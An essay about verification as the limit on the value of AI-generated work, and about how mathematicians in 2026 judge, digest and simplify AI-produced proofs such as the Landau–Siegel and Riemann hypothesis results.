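Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu apply this argument to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They argue that AI makes it easy to produce work but not to judge its quality, so people's capacity to check the output limits how much of it is useful. Murray summarizes the paper in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management.

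The formula for the cost of a correct answer, (generation + checking)/p, shows why. Suppose a patch costs $1 to generate, a developer needs half an hour to review it at $100 an hour, and half of the patches are good:

- A good patch costs (1 + 50)/0.5, or $102.
- If generation becomes free, the cost falls to $100.
- If the review takes 15 minutes, the cost falls to $52.
- If every patch is good, but the developer still reviews them all, the cost falls to $51.

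When generation is this cheap, nearly all further savings come from quicker reviews or better patches. The calculation leaves out the harm from bad patches that a reviewer accepts, and that harm could easily be the largest cost.

Catalini and his colleagues expect that companies under competitive pressure will skip some checks, and that unverified work will then enter the economy and be treated as reliable. They call this a "Trojan horse" problem. Catalini compares the risk to technical debt, the programmers' term for shortcuts that cause extra work later. He also expects companies that can take legal and financial responsibility for what their AI produces to profit most.

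As evidence that the supply of AI work is growing, they cite a rise from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year on SWE-bench, but that score comes from test suites. If maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, the supply of usable work is growing less than the score suggests. This supports the argument that checking is scarce, because running tests cannot replace maintainers' more laborious review.

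Catalini warns that using AI to check AI, the obvious remedy, can fail because two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. Iyengar's panel of eight AI judges gives direct evidence of this, since the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. Epoch AI's November test found that models preferred their own output to better human work. The warning applies less to checks that do not depend on a model's judgement, such as comparing two programs' outputs or running a proof checker, which gives the same result whichever model wrote the proof. For work with such a check, the effort of checking can fall along with the effort of generating. The bottleneck is therefore likely to be most severe for the work in the last rows of the table, and for writing and reading specifications.

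The supply of good reviewers may also shrink. People learn to judge code largely by writing and fixing it, and AI is taking over much of the entry-level work where they learn this. Catalini calls this the "missing junior loop". The paper cites research showing that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. Other causes may have contributed to that fall, and it is too early to know whether people who learn by directing AI will also become good reviewers.

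## What mathematicians say a check leaves out

A patient reader can check the Jacobian counterexample by hand. In *Mathematics and AI*, the Oxford computer scientist Goldberg (2026) uses it as her main example of an AI result that settles a famous question without adding any understanding. She compares a Lean proof to walking directions that describe every footstep. Someone who follows them will arrive without learning the route. Her verdict on the counterexample is probably too harsh, since mathematicians had explained much of it by September.

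On 20 November Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new results by how well mathematicians had "digested" them. The best digested was a proof that the equations for a fluid without friction can break down in finite time, which came with a readable paper. The paper proving the same result for the Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction, had a clear strategy but still needed a professional rewrite. The proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis had only its Lean code. All three results have formal proofs, so checking them with a proof assistant would not show these differences.

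### Fifteen per cent or fifty

Pixton, who found models unhelpful for proofs in August 2025, reassessed them in August 2026. He now uses them fairly often, but doubts that they speed up his research by more than about 15%. The main bottleneck is his own understanding, which mostly depends on how long he has thought about a subject or discussed it with other mathematicians. The tasks that models speed up for him, such as coding, never took up much of his time.

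The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports a gain of around 50% and also expects that the need to understand the mathematics will limit how fast the work can go. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a 15% gain would mean that this share used to take 13% of the person's time, and a 50% gain would mean it took a third. Both figures could be right for people who spend their days differently, or both could be wrong, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed that AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

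Pixton finds models poor at explaining other people's papers. They either bury the main points in detail or shorten the text until it is wrong, and their summaries can leave out conditions that a theorem needs. He finds them good at checking his own ideas. He writes down a statement that he only half understands, and the model may find a counterexample or a standard proof. The model can take up to three hours to give a serious reply, but he can glance at the reply quickly. If the reply is instead a long proof, he has to check whether it is correct, which may not be worth the effort.

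So far he has not found models particularly useful for solving problems. He admires results such as the unit distance disproof, but writes that they obscure how low the success rate is on problems that people have reason to believe are hard. In one case a model gave him a four-step proof. The first step contained a small observation he had missed, but the other three relied on plausible lemmas with sketchy or incorrect justifications. He spent a few days trying to repair those steps, then found a better argument himself.

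In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes a similar routine. He gives a promising argument to two or three other models, asks them what is wrong with it, and then reads it critically himself. Their objections save him time, but he does not accept the argument just because they agree with it.

Pixton also says that models have trouble with open-ended requests, such as finding a good formula for a quantity or a nice description of the cohomology of a space, which is roughly an algebraic summary of its holes. A correct answer to such a request may still not be a good one. For example, a whole number n above 1 is prime exactly when it divides (n − 1)! + 1, where (n − 1)! is the product of the numbers from 1 to n − 1. So 5 is prime because it divides 25, and 6 is not because it does not divide 121. This description is exact but impractical for finding large primes, because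 nobody knows a fast way to work with such large products. HorizonMath's rules about which formulas count are an attempt to make "good formula" checkable, and they work when people can agree in advance on what they want.

### Technical debt

Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues that the main value of a solution is the insight it gives, more than the mere fact that the problem has been solved. He had tried for years to solve a problem that Maryna Viazovska eventually solved, and he considers her solution a clear gain even for himself because it opened up work he could contribute to. He contrasts this with Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the ABC conjecture, a statement about the prime factors of a + b. Cohn has not studied the proof, but he says that even assuming it is valid, it has had little of the impact one would hope for because most mathematicians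 have not been able to follow it.

He thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at communicating the solutions. Their proofs may contain new and important ideas, but are often cryptic, poorly motivated and full of unnecessary calculation. People's first drafts can be just as bad, but mathematicians try to improve them. Cleaning up someone else's proof brings less credit than finding one, so few people have a reason to do it.

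The essay's title calls this technical debt. An impenetrable proof establishes its result, but anyone who wants to adapt it later has to work out the explanation its author skipped. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a large example. Rubinstein's guide to it is still a working draft. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation twelve days after the release, but it leaves one essential estimate unproved.

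Cohn writes that an impenetrable solution is barely progress. This seems too strong when the solution has a certificate, because people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. For example, the fast test for prime numbers that Gary Miller published in 1976 was certain to be right only if the generalized Riemann hypothesis was true. Alpöge's proof removed that condition at once.

Others can also extend a proof before anyone has explained it well. Nine days after the release, *The Extended Riemann Hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions of totally real fields*, by the company Axiom Math (2026), extended the method to many larger number systems, such as the rational numbers with √2 added. The argument relies on three results from the literature without reproving them, and the Lean code covers only the deduction from those results. If AI systems also do much of the later work, the debt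 may be less of a problem than Cohn fears, at least for proving further theorems.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, are much harsher. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read, criticize, generalize and absorb it. They call OpenAI's October release industrial pollution, because it uses up the limited attention this process depends on. The Riemann proof is evidence against their account of belief, since the Lean and Mathlib communities trusted it within a day, before anyone had read the millions of lines behind it. Their point about attention holds up better, since Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, had to ask students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite OpenAI's papers, which they say can be hard to understand and have incomplete citations.

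### Simplifying the Landau–Siegel proof

Mathematicians very quickly digested one of those papers, the nine-page proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist.

The theorem is about rules that give each prime the value 1 or −1 depending on its remainder when divided by some number q. For q = 4, the primes 5, 13 and 17 get 1, and 3, 7 and 11 get −1. The theorem says that if the L-function of such a rule is zero at a real number β between 0 and 1, then 1 − β is at least c/ln q, with the same positive constant c for every rule.

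The version by Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose there is a zero closer to 1 than that. By a classical result, almost all primes in a long range then get the value −1, when one would expect about half.
2. Take the numbers θ = a + b√q + c√2 + e√(2q), where a, b, c and e are whole numbers from 0 to N − 1. For each prime p with value −1, θᵖ differs from a copy of θ with some signs changed by a multiple of p. A simpler case shows the pattern: (1 + √2)³ is 7 + 5√2, which differs from 1 − √2 by 6 + 6√2, a multiple of 3.
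3. Because of this pattern, the values of certain polynomials at θ and two of its sign-changed copies can leave relatively few different remainders on division by a huge number P. There are more polynomials than possible lists of remainders, so two polynomials have the same list. The values of their difference are multiples of P but too small to be anything except 0.
4. By a theorem that David Masser published in 1981, a nonzero polynomial of such low degree cannot be 0 at all these points. So there is no such zero.

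OpenAI's proof has the same core, but uses a large determinant in place of steps 3 and 4. It is terse and gives no value for c. The first step towards a simpler version was Banks (2026). *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist* expands the proof to 19 pages, writing out every step, and shows that c can be 0.003. Banks drafted the text with Claude, then rewrote it and verified every line. A draft of this paper led Kerr to write his own version with help from ChatGPT.

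Green's version, which Tao called "particularly elegant", and Barreto's three-page one also appeared within weeks. *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros* (2026) then raised c to 0.01 using little more than whole-number and polynomial arithmetic and some basic calculus.

Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI to explain the main new ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks again when he gets stuck. Two months earlier, Pixton had found this the least successful use of AI. The models had since improved, and a nine-page proof is easier to explain than most. Kerr's method also tests the explanations, because a bad one will not help him complete the proof.

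### Whether clarity can be checked

A program can count pages, but length is a poor measure of clarity. Banks's paper is twice as long as OpenAI's and easier to follow, while Kerr's is short partly because it relies on Masser's theorem. Since November there has been a one-sentence proof: the generalized Riemann hypothesis for these L-functions rules out Landau–Siegel zeros. Counting every step back to a fixed library such as Mathlib would include the length of the results a proof cites. It would also favor proofs that use simple tools, which Barreto said was his aim. But the shortest formal proof may still be unreadable, like a program written in as few characters as possible.

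In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) suggests measuring a proof's strength instead. In the whole-number system built on √−5, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), so a number can split into primes in more than one way. Carl Friedrich Gauss knew nine values of d for which this never happens in the system built on √−d, the largest being 163, and believed there were no others. A tenth value would produce a zero very close to 1, so each proof that rules out such zeros limits how large a tenth value could be. Kurt Heegner proved by other methods in 1952 that there is no tenth value. Tao proposes having AI work out the limit on a tenth value for each version of the proof.

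The zero for a tenth value d would lie about 1.9/√d below 1. A rough calculation therefore puts d below about 140 million with Banks's constant and below about 10 million with the later one. A computer can search both ranges, whereas the best limit from an older method was e⁵⁵, about 8 × 10²³. By this measure the elementary proof is stronger, though not necessarily clearer.

Clarity depends on readers, so the direct way to test an explanation is to try it on them. One could give two groups of students different explanations of a proof and see which group can reconstruct it or adapt it to a new problem, but this would be too slow for scoring thousands of candidate explanations. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes recognizing a "motivated explanation" as an achievement that earns academic credit, as proving an open problem does, though somebody would still have to judge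 which explanations deserve it.

### Definitions, conjectures and theories

Definitions are even harder to check, because they are not true or false. Mathematicians chose not to count 1 as a prime because 6 would then be 2 × 3, 1 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 3 and so on, and theorems about splitting numbers into primes would need an exception. The choice is good because it makes the rest of the subject simpler.

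Goedecke (2026), in *AI is breaking our proxies for expertise*, shows how easy it is to make a bad definition by inventing the concept of numbers whose digits add up to a prime. The concept is precise, but he has no reason to think anyone should care about it. He writes that it can take years or decades to find out which concepts are worth having.

In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his own that was easy to prove and even to state. The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework to express it in. Once he had the right definitions, the rest more or less followed. A test that supplied those definitions and asked for the proof would have left out most of the work.

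Conjectures are partly checkable. A program can test one on many cases and look for a quick proof or counterexample, and a literature search can look for earlier versions. Someone still has to decide whether the conjecture is worth pursuing. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, objects that asking "what will happen to mathematics?" turns mathematicians into spectators, and wants them to ask what they want to happen. If he is right, which questions matter is partly up to mathematicians, and no checker could decide it for them.

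There is some evidence that AI has done parts of this work. Green says that "no human originality is claimed" for his version of the Landau–Siegel proof, so much of the credit for a proof that experts admire can go to Astra. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches, and Claude made a surprising choice about the central construction. Both are examples of finding a better point of view within a known problem.

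Neither is a new concept or theory that other mathematicians have taken up, and Rafi and Schneier had seen none by August. But that is weak evidence about what AI can do. If it takes years to tell whether a definition is good, nobody could yet know whether a model had written a good one in 2026.

### What the two reports recommend

Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) presents the conclusions of 32 mathematicians who met at Harvard on 22 and 23 October. They want departments to put less weight on who proved a result first, especially when an AI tool can find the argument with relatively little work. They would instead give credit for new questions and conjectures, software, formalization and exposition, including turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. They recommend formal proof as a supplement to existing practice, and say that neither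 formal nor AI-based checking relieves authors of responsibility for what they claim.

The other report comes from Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes its summary, which lists the work for which human expertise will remain essential:

- identifying promising questions
- providing key ideas
- assessing whether AI results are reliable
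- developing understanding
- turning discoveries into something people can use

This list is more vulnerable to advances in AI than the Harvard recommendations, because it partly predicts what AI will not be able to do. Proof checkers already do much of the assessing of reliability for results with a Lean proof, and AI has contributed key ideas to some of the year's largest theorems. The Harvard recommendations are mostly about what to reward, so they could still apply even if AI became better at all the work they reward. Both groups have a stake in the future of their profession, so their claims that it will remain necessary should be treated with some caution.

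In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics with AI*, a draft vision for the Netherlands, Brune and van Erven (2026) call for people to remain responsible for understanding a result and judging its value, whatever AI can do.

András Juhász of Oxford writes in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the worry about understanding often gets mixed up with a worry about jobs, a fear he admits to sharing. He thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or AI make the discoveries, and he sees no reason to keep problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. Matt Baker, who has used AI to prove and formalize theorems, stresses in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026) that it has also helped him understand ideas better.

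In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) expect AI to uncover a large amount of highly interesting mathematics very soon, and they see interpreting it as mathematicians' job. They would judge job candidates less by papers alone and more by talks, discussion and oral examination. An examiner can ask follow-up questions, so an oral examination tests understanding in a way a finished proof no longer does.

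The Landau–Siegel case is good evidence that people can come to understand a correct result within weeks, and that AI can help them do so. It is a favourable case, though, because the proof is short, the theorem is famous, and many experts were eager to work on it. Most of the October papers probably have far fewer interested readers.

### How quickly these accounts date

These people are not a random sample of mathematicians. Pixton calls his note a snapshot and expects the usefulness of models to vary greatly between people and problems. People who write essays about AI probably have stronger views than those who don't. Larger groups do not agree either. According to Goedecke, almost 5,000 mathematicians, including 25 Fields medalists, signed a declaration that the mass production of true-or-false answers could destroy fertile ground. For *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility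 that AI might eclipse them*, an Understanding AI reporter spoke to more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia that summer and was surprised by how many were optimistic about their own work. A fair number said AI had helped their research, though only in limited ways.

Claims about what AI can do go out of date fastest. dynomight's impression of language models went from "toys" in 2024 to "holy god" in early 2026. Pixton gave his 15% figure before GPT-6 Astra's October proofs were released, and he had already changed his mind about proofs somewhat within a year. In September Goldberg wrote that really deep problems, which AI could not yet approach, would probably take decades. She did not say which problems she meant, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came eight weeks later. Gowers's August remark that models lack a sense of which lines to abandon may also be out of date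 already, as he expected.

Claims about what mathematicians want from a proof seem to last longer. DeMillo and Lipton made theirs in 1979, about programs and proofs that people wrote by hand. The arguments of 2026 are still mostly about how much of mathematics is left once everyone knows that a theorem is true.
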